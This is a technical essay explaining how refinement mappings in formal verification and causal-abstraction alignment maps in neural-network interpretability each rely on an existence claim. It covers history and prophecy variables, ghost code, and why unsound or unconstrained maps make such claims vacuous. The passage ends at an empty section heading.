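# Soundness conditions on auxiliary variables and the vacuity of unconstrained neural alignment maps

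## Two ways of mapping a detailed system to a simpler one

Many systems can be described at more than one level of detail. A processor moves bits between registers, and a programmer describes the same events as sorting a list. A neural network multiplies long lists of numbers, and a researcher may suspect that the multiplications amount to comparing two objects. Researchers in two fields ask when the detailed system counts as carrying out the simpler description. Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs meet their requirements, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of trained neural networks. Researchers in both take a broadly similar approach. They look for a map from the states of the detailed system to the states of the simpler one, under which the two systems change in step with each other.

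Verification researchers call such a map a refinement mapping. In interpretability, the corresponding relation between a network and an algorithm is called causal abstraction, and the alignment map is the part of the map that researchers have to search for.

### Refinement mappings

In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) model each possible execution of a system as a behaviour, which is an infinite sequence of states. A state assigns a value to every variable, and a step is a pair of successive states. A specification is a condition on whole behaviours. For a clock that displays only the hour, the sequence 12, 1, 2 and so on satisfies the specification, while a sequence that begins 12, 5, 3 does not.

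If the clock also displays minutes, then between two changes of the hour there are 59 steps in which the minute changes and the hour stays the same. An hour-clock specification that ruled out these steps would wrongly rule out every clock with a minute display. Lamport and Merz therefore write only specifications that allow stuttering steps, which leave all of the specification's own variables unchanged. Stuttering also allows every behaviour to be infinite, because the behaviour of a system that halts ends in stuttering steps that continue forever.

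Verifiers usually write a specification as a state machine, which consists of a condition on the first state and a condition on steps. A behaviour satisfies the state machine if its first state meets the initial condition and every step either meets the step condition or is a stuttering step. Some specifications also require that something eventually happens, for example that the clock never stops, and verifiers check this requirement separately.

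A specification's external variables describe what an observer of the system sees, while its internal variables serve only to describe how the external ones change. For example, the natural way to specify a queue uses the list of elements waiting in it, although no user of the queue ever sees that list. Verifiers hide the internal variables when they compare systems. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, illustrates hiding with a digital clock that becomes an hour clock when tape covers its minute display. Formally, a visible behaviour satisfies a specification with a hidden variable if, after possibly adding or removing stuttering steps, one can choose a value for that variable in each state so that the completed behaviour satisfies the full specification.

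With hiding in place, one specification implements another if every behaviour that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Two specifications are equivalent if each implements the other.

Proving an implementation directly can be hard, and the hidden variables are the reason. Given a run of the lower-level system, the verifier has to produce values for the higher-level system's internal variables at every moment, and the right value at one moment may depend on the entire run, including its future. In 1988 Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, gave an account of the case in which the work is much lighter, because the right value depends only on the current state. If a program stores a queue in an array, for example, one can read the list of waiting elements off the contents of the array at any moment, with no knowledge of what happened earlier. A function *f*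 from lower-level states to higher-level states is a refinement mapping if it meets these conditions:

1. *f* leaves the external variables as they are.
2. *f* takes every initial state of the lower-level system to an initial state of the higher-level one.
3. Whenever the lower-level system can step from a reachable state *s* to a state *t*, the higher-level system allows the step from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*t*), or else that step changes none of its variables.

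A reachable state is one that occurs in some normal run of the system. The conditions concern single states and steps, but together they show that whole runs correspond. Applying *f* to each state of a lower-level run gives a sequence that starts correctly by the second condition and continues correctly by the third, so it is a run of the higher-level system. By the first condition, an observer sees the same thing in both runs.

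### The averaging example

Lamport and Merz illustrate the method with a system that receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers received so far. It has two external variables. The variable *in* holds either a newly arrived integer or the marker *ready*, and *out* holds the latest average. At the start, *in* is *ready* and *out* is 0. An input step changes *in* from *ready* to some integer, and an output step changes it back to *ready* and sets *out* to the new average.

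Specification A describes this system with two internal variables: *sum*, the total of the integers averaged so far, and *num*, their count. An input step changes neither. An output step adds *in* to *sum*, adds 1 to *num*, and sets *out* to *sum* divided by *num*. Specification B has a single internal variable, *seq*, which stores the whole sequence of inputs. An input step appends the new integer to *seq*. An output step sets *out* to the average of the numbers in *seq* and does not change *seq*.

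To show that B implements A, we must compute values of *num* and *sum* from each state of B. The mapping needs two cases because B stores a number as soon as it arrives, while A does not count it until the output step. When *in* is *ready*, *num* is the length of *seq* and *sum* is the total of its elements. When *in* holds an integer, they are the length and total of *seq* without its last element. For the inputs 3 and −2, the mapping gives the following values.

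| State | *in* | *out* | *seq* in B | *num* from the mapping | *sum* from the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ready | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ready | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | ready | ½ | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

Removing the column for *seq* leaves the start of a run of A. In the general case, B's initial state, with an empty *seq*, maps to *num* and *sum* both equal to zero. On an input step, *seq* grows by one element, but the mapping starts to exclude the last element, so *num* and *sum* do not change, as A requires. On an output step, the mapping includes the last element again, so *num* rises by 1 and *sum* rises by that element. A requires *sum* to rise by *in*, so the last element of *seq* must equal *in*.

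B's step condition does not guarantee that they are equal. In a state where *in* is 42 and *seq* contains only the number 7, B allows a step that outputs 7. Under the mapping, *sum* then goes from 0 to 7, where A requires 42. But no run of B reaches such a state, because the step that puts an integer in *in* also appends it to *seq*. This is why the third condition includes the word "reachable". In a written proof, the verifier states an invariant, which is a formula true in every reachable state. The verifier shows that the invariant holds initially and that each step preserves it, then uses it to check the mapping. For B, the useful part of the invariant is that whenever *in* holds an integer, *seq* ends with that integer.

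In the other direction, there is no refinement mapping from A to B. Suppose A receives 3 and then −2 in one run, and −2 and then 3 in another. After the second output, both runs are in the same state: *in* is *ready*, *out* is ½, *num* is 2 and *sum* is 1. Under B's rules, *seq* starts empty and gains each input in turn, so it must be ⟨3, −2⟩ in the first run and ⟨−2, 3⟩ in the second. A refinement mapping is a function of A's state, so it can't give *seq* both values for the same state.

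A still implements B. If we add to each state in any run of A the list of inputs received so far, the result is a run of B with the same visible inputs and averages. The two specifications are equivalent. Suitable values of *seq* exist for every run of A, but the current state of A does not determine them because they depend on the run's past. A refinement mapping is therefore sufficient but not necessary for one specification to implement another.

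### Causal abstraction

A neural network transforms its input in layers. Each layer produces a vector of real numbers, the hidden state, in which each number is the activation of one neuron. For a given layer, $h = f(x)$ is the hidden state that the network computes from the input $x$, and $y = g(h)$ is the output that the remaining layers compute from $h$. Researchers can read and overwrite each number in $h$ exactly, which they cannot do with brains or economies, and their tests rely heavily on this.

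The simpler system is an algorithm, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) represents as a causal graph. The graph has input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for intermediate results. Arrows show which nodes feed into which, and they form no loops. Each non-input node has a fixed function that computes its value from the values of the nodes that feed into it.

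A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input consists of four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. It is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). The task comes from psychology. David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983 as a test of abstract reasoning, because solving it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not.

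Several algorithms compute the answer. The "both equality relations" algorithm has two inner nodes, $v_1$ for whether $x_1 = x_2$ and $v_2$ for whether $x_3 = x_4$, and compares them at the end. The "left equality relation" algorithm computes only $v_1$ and does the rest in one final step. The "identity of first argument" algorithm copies $x_1$ into an inner node and computes the answer in the final step. All three give the right answer on every input, so comparing inputs with outputs can't distinguish them.

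Interventions can distinguish the two algorithms. An intervention sets a node to a chosen value and runs the rest of the computation as usual. An interchange intervention uses the value that the node takes on another input. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), for which the correct answer is false, and the source input is (A, E, F, F). In the "both equality relations" algorithm, $v_1$ is false on the source. Putting that value into the base computation, where $v_2$ is also false, changes the output to true. In the "identity of first argument" algorithm, the inner node holds A on both inputs, so the intervention leaves the output false.

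One can do the same to a network by replacing part of the hidden state on a base input with the value it takes on a source input. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, express the requirement in one equation. Let $L_i$ be the complete state of the network after an intervention $i$, let $\tau$ translate network states into algorithm states, and let $\omega$ translate network interventions into algorithm interventions. Then

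$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)},$$

where $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm after the translated intervention. Intervening first and translating afterwards has to give the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards. The conditions on a refinement mapping have a similar form, with steps in the place of interventions. The two fields do in fact touch: Geiger and colleagues observe that abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis from the 1970s, is a special case of their framework.

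For some networks the translation is easy to see. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network they built by hand for the equality task. Its inputs encode the four objects as numbers, and the four neurons in its first layer hold $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_4$ and $x_4 - x_3$, with zero in place of any negative result. The first two neurons are both zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they correspond to $v_1$. The other two correspond to $v_2$.

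Training tends to spread one piece of information over many neurons and to involve each neuron in several. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects the test, using a network with only two hidden neurons. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs true if the total exceeds 1.8. The proposed algorithm copies the first input into $v_1$ and the second into $v_2$, and outputs true if both are true.

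With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing $v_1$ in the algorithm makes both nodes true, so the output is true. In the network, the hidden state is about (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Replacing the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), a total of 1.54, and the output is false. If $v_1$ has to correspond to the first neuron, the algorithm is therefore not a causal abstraction of the network. But the network does encode the first input, along a direction 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees makes its two coordinates equal to the two inputs. Replacing the first coordinate and then rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), a total of 1.88, and the output is true, as in the algorithm.

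An alignment map generalises this rotation. It is an invertible function $\varphi$ that re-describes the hidden state $h$ as a vector of the same size, $z = \varphi(h)$, whose coordinates go by the name of latent variables. The researcher divides the latent variables into blocks, one for each inner node of the algorithm and one for whatever is left over. An interchange intervention on $v_1$ then produces the hidden state

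$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(z_{v_1}^{\text{source}},\; z_{v_2}^{\text{base}},\; z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\big),$$

from which the network computes its output in the ordinary way. Since $\varphi$ is invertible, the new description contains exactly the information in the old one, and every altered vector $z$ leads back to some hidden state. It need not be a hidden state that any input produces. In the network for logical "and", the neuron-by-neuron exchange led to (0.60, 0.94), which occurs on none of the four possible inputs.

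Perfect agreement is rare in networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers use a graded measure called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the corresponding intervention. It is a weaker test than the equation of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues because it compares only outputs and covers only interventions whose values come from actual inputs.

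### Distributed alignment search

One can find the rotation by eye in the network with two neurons. For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from data. The researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". The researcher also has to choose the layer and how many latent variables to reserve for each inner node.

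To make a training example, one draws a base input, one or more source inputs, and a choice of inner nodes to exchange, then runs the algorithm with that exchange. The output is the target. One then performs the corresponding exchange in the network using the current $\varphi$ and measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the target. Gradient descent adjusts $\varphi$ in small steps to reduce the discrepancy. The network and the algorithm stay frozen, and only $\varphi$, the map between them, changes. In the original version, $\varphi$ is a rotation of the hidden state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues remark that any invertible and differentiable function would work in principle, though it would be harder to implement efficiently.

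Their experiment on the equality task shows how much the rotation adds. They trained a three-layer network until it made no errors, then looked for each algorithm in each layer. Because the answer is either true or false, guessing would give an IIA of about 0.5. For the "both equality relations" algorithm, the best rotation of a first layer with 16 neurons reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search that matched variables with groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. In the third layer, even the best rotation for this algorithm scored about 0.5. The "identity of first argument" algorithm stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. The researchers concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm", based on the perfect score and on a further test in which they could not break the representation of $x_1 = x_2$ down into the identities of the objects.

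The contrast between the algorithms is evidence because they give the same outputs for the same inputs and the search treated them alike. But the search only considered rotations, so a low score shows only that it found no suitable rotation. Some other invertible function might have done better.

### Which maps to allow

Causal abstraction and proof by refinement mapping both rest on a claim of the form "there exists a map such that …", which becomes easier to satisfy as the set of permitted maps grows. For the same network, the algorithm for logical "and" fails the test if the only permitted map is the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are, but passes once rotations are permitted. Geiger, Harding and Icard accordingly define implementing a computation relative to a class of permitted translations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, likewise define equivalence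 between a network and an algorithm relative to a chosen family of alignment maps.

Choosing rotations assumes that networks encode information in linear subspaces of the hidden state. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this assumption, and there is growing evidence that some networks encode some information in other ways, which is a reason to permit more maps. But permitting every invertible function goes too far, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a suitable map then always exists under mild assumptions. Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem decades earlier. An early proposal, which Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate with a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, was that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping carries the transitions of one to the transitions of the other. Many philosophers later concluded from a series of "triviality arguments"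 that the criterion had to be stricter.

Verifiers instead require a refinement mapping to leave the external variables unchanged and to compute the internal ones from the current state alone. In the averaging example, this restriction has the opposite fault. It excludes the only map that could take A to B, because that map would need information about past states, so the method fails to show that A implements B, even though it does. Verifiers keep the restriction and add an auxiliary variable to A that supplies the missing information without changing any of A's behaviours.

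## Adding a variable without changing behaviour: the soundness condition and history variables

In the averaging example, a verifier can map A to B after adding a variable to A that records the order of the inputs. But a new variable needs rules for its initial value and how it changes, and careless rules can change what the rest of the system can do. A proof about the enlarged system would then not establish anything about the original.

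Let $S$ be a specification, and let $S^a$ be the same specification with a variable $a$ added. Lamport and Merz call $a$ an auxiliary variable only if hiding it gives back a specification equivalent to $S$. If $\exists a$ stands for hiding $a$, this soundness condition is

$$S \;\equiv\; \exists a : S^a.$$

They check the condition with $S$'s internal variables still visible. This is stricter than comparing only external behaviour, and it guarantees that the two specifications have the same external behaviour.

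### The two halves of the condition

The equivalence has to hold in both directions, so the condition has two halves. Lamport and Merz label them AV1 and AV2:

- **AV1.** Every behaviour of $S^a$ is also a behaviour of $S$.
- **AV2.** From every behaviour of $S$, one can obtain a behaviour of $S^a$ by choosing a value of $a$ for each state, after adding stuttering steps if necessary.

If AV1 holds, the new variable adds no behaviours. If AV2 holds, it removes none.

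Suppose a verifier wants to show that $S$ implements $T$ and has shown that $S^a$ implements $T$, where $a$ is not one of $T$'s variables. Take any behaviour of $S$. By AV2, some choice of values for $a$ turns it into a behaviour of $S^a$, which satisfies $T$. Since $T$ does not restrict $a$, and stuttering steps do not affect whether a behaviour satisfies $T$, the original behaviour also satisfies $T$, and so $S$ implements $T$.

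This argument uses AV2 but not AV1. To see what AV1 contributes, consider a counter $x$ that starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step. Suppose we add a variable $a$ that is always 1 or 2, and change the step so that $x$ rises by $a$. The enlarged system still allows every run of the original, with $a$ equal to 1 throughout, so anything we prove about $x$ in the enlarged system is true of the original. But the enlarged counter can skip numbers, so we can't use it to prove that the original never does. AV1 rules out such additions. When both conditions hold, $S^a$ implements $T$ exactly when $S$ does, and a counterexample found in $S^a$ is also a counterexample for $S$.

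Lamport and Merz get AV1 almost for free from the way they add variables. The step condition of a state machine is usually a list of alternatives, such as "an input step or an output step", which they call elementary actions. They keep the initial condition $I$ and every elementary action $E$ and only attach further requirements:

$$I^a = I \land J, \qquad E^a = E \land K,$$

where $\land$ means "and", and $J$ and $K$ may mention $a$. They also require $a$ to keep its value in any stuttering step of $S$. A step that satisfies $E \land K$ satisfies $E$, so no new behaviour can appear. Extra requirements can only remove behaviours, which leaves AV2 as the half that needs a proof.

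For this they use a more convenient condition, AX. It holds if, for every behaviour $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of $S$, there are states $s^a_1, s^a_2, \dots$ that differ from the originals only in the value of $a$ and meet two requirements:

1. The state $s^a_1$ satisfies $I^a$.
2. Whenever the step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ satisfies an elementary action $E$, the step from $s^a_i$ to $s^a_{i+1}$ satisfies $E^a$.

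AX implies AV2 because each step of the new sequence is then either an allowed step of $S^a$ or a stuttering step in which $a$ stays the same. AX is stricter than AV2 because it matches states one to one and adds no stuttering steps. Some proofs need extra steps. For example, an hour clock implements a clock with a hidden minute display, but a refinement mapping needs 59 minute changes between two hour changes. Lamport and Merz add these steps using another kind of auxiliary variable, a stuttering variable, for which they establish AV1 and AV2 directly.

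### The history rule

A history variable $h$ records information about past states. The rule for adding one allows only equations as extra requirements:

$$I^h = I \land (h = f), \qquad E^h = E \land (h' = F).$$

Here $h'$ is the value of $h$ after the step. The expression $f$ may use the variables of $S$. The expression $F$, which can be different for each elementary action, may use the values of those variables before and after the step, and the value of $h$ before it.

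The proof of AX is by induction along the behaviour. Given any behaviour $s_1, s_2, \dots$ of $S$, let $h_1$ be the value of $f$ in $s_1$. The state $s_1$ satisfies $I$, so extending it with $h = h_1$ gives a state that satisfies $I^h$.

Suppose we have chosen values up to $h_i$. If the next step satisfies an elementary action $E$, let $h_{i+1}$ be the value of $F$ for that action, computed from $s_i$, $s_{i+1}$ and $h_i$. The step then satisfies both $E$ and $h' = F$, so it satisfies $E^h$. If the step satisfies more than one elementary action, we can use the $F$ of any of them, because the step condition of $S^h$ needs only one of its alternatives to hold. If the next step is a stuttering step, let $h_{i+1} = h_i$. This gives every state a suitable value of $h$.

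The induction can always continue because, for any step $S$ takes, the equation $h' = F$ has a solution for $h'$ and doesn't restrict $S$'s own variables.

Some specifications also include a requirement $L$ that something eventually happens. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, leave $L$ unchanged when they add $h$. Since $h$ does not occur in $L$, hiding $h$ before imposing $L$ is equivalent to hiding it afterwards, so the two specifications remain equivalent when $L$ is included.

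### The missing mapping

The rule lets us add the record of past inputs that the averaging example lacked. Specification A has two elementary actions, the input step and the output step. The variable $h$ starts as the empty sequence, an input step appends the new integer to it, and an output step leaves it unchanged. Two runs that receive the same integers in a different order can still agree on all of A's own variables, but they differ in $h$. The refinement mapping from $A^h$ to B sets *seq* equal to $h$.

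Initially both are empty. An input step of $A^h$ appends the new integer to $h$ and leaves *out* alone, which is what B requires of *seq* and *out*. An output step takes more work, because $A^h$ computes the average from *sum* and *num*, and B computes it from *seq*. The results agree if, whenever *in* holds an integer,

$$\textit{sum} + \textit{in} = \text{total of } h \quad\text{and}\quad \textit{num} + 1 = \text{length of } h.$$

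To prove this, the verifier adds a second clause to the invariant: when *in* is *ready*, *sum* is the total of $h$ and *num* is its length. The second clause holds at the start, when everything is zero or empty. An input step appends to $h$ the integer that it puts into *in*, so if the second clause holds before the step, the first holds after it. An output step adds *in* to *sum* and 1 to *num*, so if the first clause holds before the step, the second holds after it. So $A^h$ implements B, and by AV2, A implements B.

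In the averaging example, $h$ records a value that the step has just produced. Sometimes it must record a value that the step is about to overwrite, so $F$ may use both old and new values. Lamport and Merz describe a server that receives integers and replies whether each is the largest so far, the smallest, both or neither. One specification stores the set of all past inputs, and another stores only the minimum and maximum. To map the second to the first, they add a history variable that holds the set. The server writes its reply to the variable that held the integer, so the reply step adds that variable's old value to the set.

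The higher-level specifications in these examples store more than any implementation needs. Lamport and Merz acknowledge that this could be considered a fault, but reply that the extra information sometimes makes a specification simpler. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, makes the same case for averaging. Storing the whole sequence is arguably the clearest way to say what the output should be, although an implementation could store only the count, since the count times the previous average gives the sum. The history variable adds nothing to the finished system because it exists only in the proof.

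History variables are also useful when no second specification is involved. To prove that one kind of action always happens before another, a verifier can add a variable that records which actions have occurred. The ordering requirement then becomes an invariant.

### Variables that remove behaviours

Return to the counter $x$ that starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step. Add a variable $h$ that starts at 0, and attach two requirements to the step:

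$$h' = h + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad h' \le 3.$$

Only the first has the form that the history rule prescribes. After three steps, $x$ and $h$ are both 3. A fourth step would have to set $h$ to 4 while keeping it no greater than 3, which is impossible. So $x$ can't increase either, and the system can only stutter from then on.

In the enlarged specification, $x$ never exceeds 3. A verifier who treated $h$ as a legitimate auxiliary variable would wrongly conclude that the original counter never exceeds 3. AV1 holds because every run of the enlarged system is a possible run of the counter, one that halts early. AV2 fails because no values of $h$ allow the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

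A bounded $h$ can obey the history rule without removing any behaviours. If the only requirement were $h' = \min(h+1, 3)$, $h$ would never exceed 3, but it would stay at 3 while $x$ continued to rise.

A proof that $S^a$ implements $T$ establishes $T$ only for the behaviours of $S$ for which suitable values of $a$ exist. The fewer such behaviours there are, the more specifications $S^a$ implements. Suppose the initial condition requires $h$ to be both 0 and 1. No state can begin a behaviour, so $S^h$ has no behaviours, and "every behaviour of $S^h$ satisfies $T$" is true for every $T$. $S^h$ then implements both the specification that $x$ is always 0 and the specification that $x$ eventually passes 100. An unsound auxiliary variable can therefore make refinement vacuous, meaning that the relation holds whatever $S$ does and whatever $T$ requires.

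A contradictory step condition has a milder effect. Lamport and Merz distinguish an action that no step can satisfy from a specification that no behaviour can satisfy. If no step can satisfy the action, the system stands still, because stuttering is always allowed. A verifier could then prove anything that is true of a counter stuck at 0, but not that the counter passes 100.

The distinction disappears when a specification requires progress. Suppose the original counter must keep rising forever, and the verifier adds the variable with $h' \le 3$ while leaving that requirement unchanged, as the usual procedure prescribes. The counter must then pass 3, but the new constraint prevents it. The enlarged specification therefore has no behaviours and implements every specification, even though its initial condition is satisfiable and its first three steps look normal.

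### Rules proved once

Checking the augmented specification against $T$ does not expose such errors, because the bound on the counter does hold in every reachable state of $S^h$. The verifier has to check the soundness condition itself, and the half that would catch these errors is the harder one to check by machine.

Lamport and Merz write specifications in TLA+. Its model checker, TLC, can test a small finite version of a specification by exploring the reachable states. TLC can test AV1, which requires that $S^a$ implement $S$, because every variable of $S$ already has a value in each behaviour of $S^a$. AV2 requires the reverse, that $S$ implement $S^a$ with $a$ hidden, so the checker would have to find out whether a suitable sequence of values for $a$ exists. In *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*, Lamport (2019) reports that neither TLC nor the TLA+ proof system handles hiding.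 He expects that TLC never will, because deciding whether a behaviour satisfies a formula with a hidden variable is inherently difficult. In his 2025 book, he still knows of no TLA+ tool that handles it.

In 2016 Ron Pressler, a TLA+ user, worried on a mailing list that checking that the added variables are legitimate seemed no easier than checking the original claim that one specification implements another. Stephan Merz (2016) replied in *Correctness of refinement mapping* that users do not have to check each case, because they introduce the variable by following a fixed pattern, and a single proof covers every use of that pattern. In his example rule, the original specification implies the augmented one with $h$ hidden, which is the AV2 direction.

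Lamport and Merz later stated the history rule as a theorem whose hypotheses are "purely syntactic", concerning only how the user writes the new initial condition and actions, and which variables appear in $f$ and $F$. A person can check them by reading the specification, without knowing what the system does. The variable with $h' \le 3$ does not meet them, because the extra inequality is not part of the pattern. The theorem does not cover every harmless variable. Adding the requirement $h' \ge 0$ to a history variable that counts upwards from 0 would remove no behaviours, but the user would need a separate argument to show this.

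### Keeping auxiliary values out of the program

A similar rule for programs written as a series of instructions dates from 1976, when it formed part of a proof method for parallel programs. An auxiliary variable may appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables, and not in tests that decide which instruction runs next. These assignments may read the program's real variables. Once the proof is complete, one can delete the auxiliary assignments, and the result still holds for the remaining program as long as it does not mention auxiliary variables.

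A small example shows why the method needed such variables. Two processes each add 1 to a shared variable $x$, taking turns to access it. If $x$ starts at 0 it ends at 2, but the method's other rules can't prove this. They can't even prove that $x$ stays between 0 and 2, because an increment from 2 would break the bound, and the value of $x$ alone doesn't rule one out. So the verifier adds variables $y$ and $z$, both starting at 0. One process sets $y$ to 1 as it increments $x$, and the other sets $z$ to 1. Whenever neither process is in the middle of its update, $x = y + z$. At the end $y$ and $z$ are both 1, so $x$ is 2, and the verifier can then delete $y$ and $z$.

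The faulty counter breaks this rule as well. Written as a program, it would increase $x$ only if $h$ were less than 3, so an auxiliary variable would control a real one. Forbidding all such influence is sufficient for soundness but not necessary, because AV2 requires only that each behaviour remain possible with some values of the added variable. Prophecy variables rely on this weaker requirement.

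Programming tools now apply the restriction to whole pieces of code. *The Spirit of Ghost Code*, by Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich, traces the idea of an auxiliary variable to work by Peter Lucas in 1968 and describes how it gradually widened into "ghost code", which programmers write only to help with specification and proof. A compiler can erase ghost code without observably changing the program's result. AdaCore's course material *Ghost Code* gives the basic rule that a program may copy a real variable into a ghost variable but not the other way round. The F* tutorial *Ghost Computations* extends this rule to functions, so code that the compiler keeps may not depend on a ghost function's return value.

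A ghost field can affect a program even if its value is never assigned to a real variable. Suppose a program compares two records that differ only in a ghost field. The records are unequal while the field exists and equal once the compiler has erased it, so the program may take a different branch after erasure. Filliâtre and colleagues therefore track ghost values with a type system, a set of rules that the compiler applies to every expression. In their verification tool, Why3, a queue can store its real data in two lists and carry a ghost field that lists its contents in order. If a programmer computes a new value from the ghost field, Why3 treats the result as ghost too and rejects code that stores it in a real field.

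They also require ghost code to terminate. Any claim about the result of a computation is vacuously true if the computation never produces one, so a programmer could use a ghost loop that runs forever to prove anything about the surrounding program. The specification without behaviours causes the same failure. For a small language with both restrictions, Filliâtre and colleagues proved that erasing ghost code from a well-typed program doesn't change whether it terminates and, if it does, leaves it with the corresponding result. Not every tool they surveyed enforced termination; VCC, a verifier for C programs, assumed it.

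## Predicting the future without constraining it: prophecy variables

Some refinement mappings need information about future steps, which a history variable can't supply because it only records past ones. Abadi and Lamport trace this need to higher-level specifications that make a choice earlier than necessary. In one of their examples, two systems each display ten arbitrary values in sequence. The first chooses all ten before displaying any, and the second chooses each value as it displays it. An observer can't tell them apart, but a mapping from the second to the first has to produce all ten values at the start, when nothing in the second system's present or past determines them.

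A prophecy variable is an auxiliary variable that holds a prediction about what the system will do. The prediction is useful only if it restricts what the system does next, so an auxiliary value ends up controlling real ones, which the rule for ghost code forbids. Adding the variable is still sound as long as every behaviour of the original system remains possible under some prediction.

### An input that may be undone

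Lamport and Merz explain the idea with a variant of the averaging system. Suppose an observer sees only the output, so that *in* becomes an internal variable of specification A. Specification C adds one action to A, undo, which discards an integer that has arrived but not yet been averaged. It sets *in* back to *ready* and changes nothing else. The observer can't see an input followed by an undo, so C allows exactly the same visible behaviours as A.

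No refinement mapping shows that C implements A, even with history variables. Suppose C has just received its first integer, 3. C may output 3 in its next step, and A can output 3 only when its own *in* is 3, so the mapping must set A's *in* to 3. But C may instead undo the input, receive 5 and output 5. A has no undo action, so once its *in* is 3, it can only output 3. The right value for A's *in* therefore depends on what C does next, which history variables can't determine because both continuations have the same past.

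So we add a variable $p$ to C, whose value is always *do* or *undo*. It predicts whether the next output or undo step will be an output or an undo. Initially $p$ may have either value. An input step leaves it alone. An output step can happen only if $p$ is *do*, an undo step can happen only if $p$ is *undo*, and after either of them $p$ may again take either value. The refinement mapping keeps *sum* and *num* as they are and sets A's *in* to *ready* whenever $p$ is *undo*, which hides the inputs that C is going to discard. Here C receives 3, undoes it, receives 5 and outputs the average:

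| State | *in* in C | *out* | $p$ | *in* from the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ready | 0 | undo | ready |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | undo | ready |
| 3 | ready | 0 | do | ready |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | do | 5 |
| 5 | ready | 5 | do or undo | ready |

The first two steps become stuttering steps of A, and the last two are an ordinary input and output.

Lamport and Merz point out that this example has another solution. A stuttering variable could add a step just before each output, and the mapping could treat that step as the moment when A receives its input. This works only because the example unrealistically hides the inputs. If an observer could see them arrive, the mapping could not postpone them.

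### The prophecy rule

The general rule starts from a set $P$ of possible predictions and an elementary action $A_i$ for each $i$ in $P$. The variable $p$ predicts which of these actions will happen next. If $B$ stands for any other elementary action, the rule for adding $p$ is

$$I^p = I \land (p \in P), \qquad A_i^p = A_i \land (p = i) \land (p' \in P), \qquad B^p = B \land (p' = p).$$

As with history variables, $p$ keeps its value in stuttering steps. The condition $p = i$ enforces the current prediction, and $p' \in P$ makes the next one, which must be allowed to be any member of $P$.

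AV1, the half of the soundness condition that forbids new behaviours, holds because the rule only adds requirements. To show AV2, which forbids losing behaviours, we start with a complete behaviour of the original specification. Each non-stuttering step satisfies at least one elementary action, and we pick one for each such step. We then set $p$ in each state to the index $i$ of the next $A_i$ step from that point on, or to any fixed member of $P$ if there is no such step.

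These values satisfy the new specification. The initial value is in $P$. When an $A_i$ step happens, $p$ equals $i$, because that step was the next one, and the value after it is again in $P$. During any other step, the next $A_i$ step stays the same, so $p$ does not change. The new specification therefore still allows every behaviour of the original, with correct predictions in $p$.

The proof reads the predictions off a behaviour that is already complete. Nothing has to work out the future while the system runs.

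### A coin that may only land heads

A coin $c$ starts as *unflipped* and can take one step, to *heads* or to *tails*. We want to show that it implements a second coin, whose result is fixed from the start by a hidden variable $v$ that the flip copies into $c$. Before the flip, the first coin's state does not determine $v$. So we add a prophecy variable $p$ with values in $P = \{\textit{heads}, \textit{tails}\}$ and let the mapping set $v$ to $p$ before the flip and to $c$ afterwards. Every run of the first coin is still possible, with $p$ correctly predicting its result.

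Now suppose the verifier allows only *heads* as the initial prediction but still enforces it. The tails step requires $p$ to be *tails*, so the coin never lands tails in the enlarged specification. A verifier who trusted the variable would conclude that every flip of the real coin lands heads. AV1 still holds, since a run that lands heads is also a run of the original. AV2 fails, because no value of $p$ can accompany a run that lands tails.

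Dropping the enforcement as well would restore soundness, because the coin could land either way while $v$ was *heads*, so every original run would be possible again. But the mapping would no longer work, because $v$ would be *heads* just before a flip that came up tails. The proof therefore needs enforcement, and with enforcement, soundness requires every prediction to be available.

### Predictions that cannot come true

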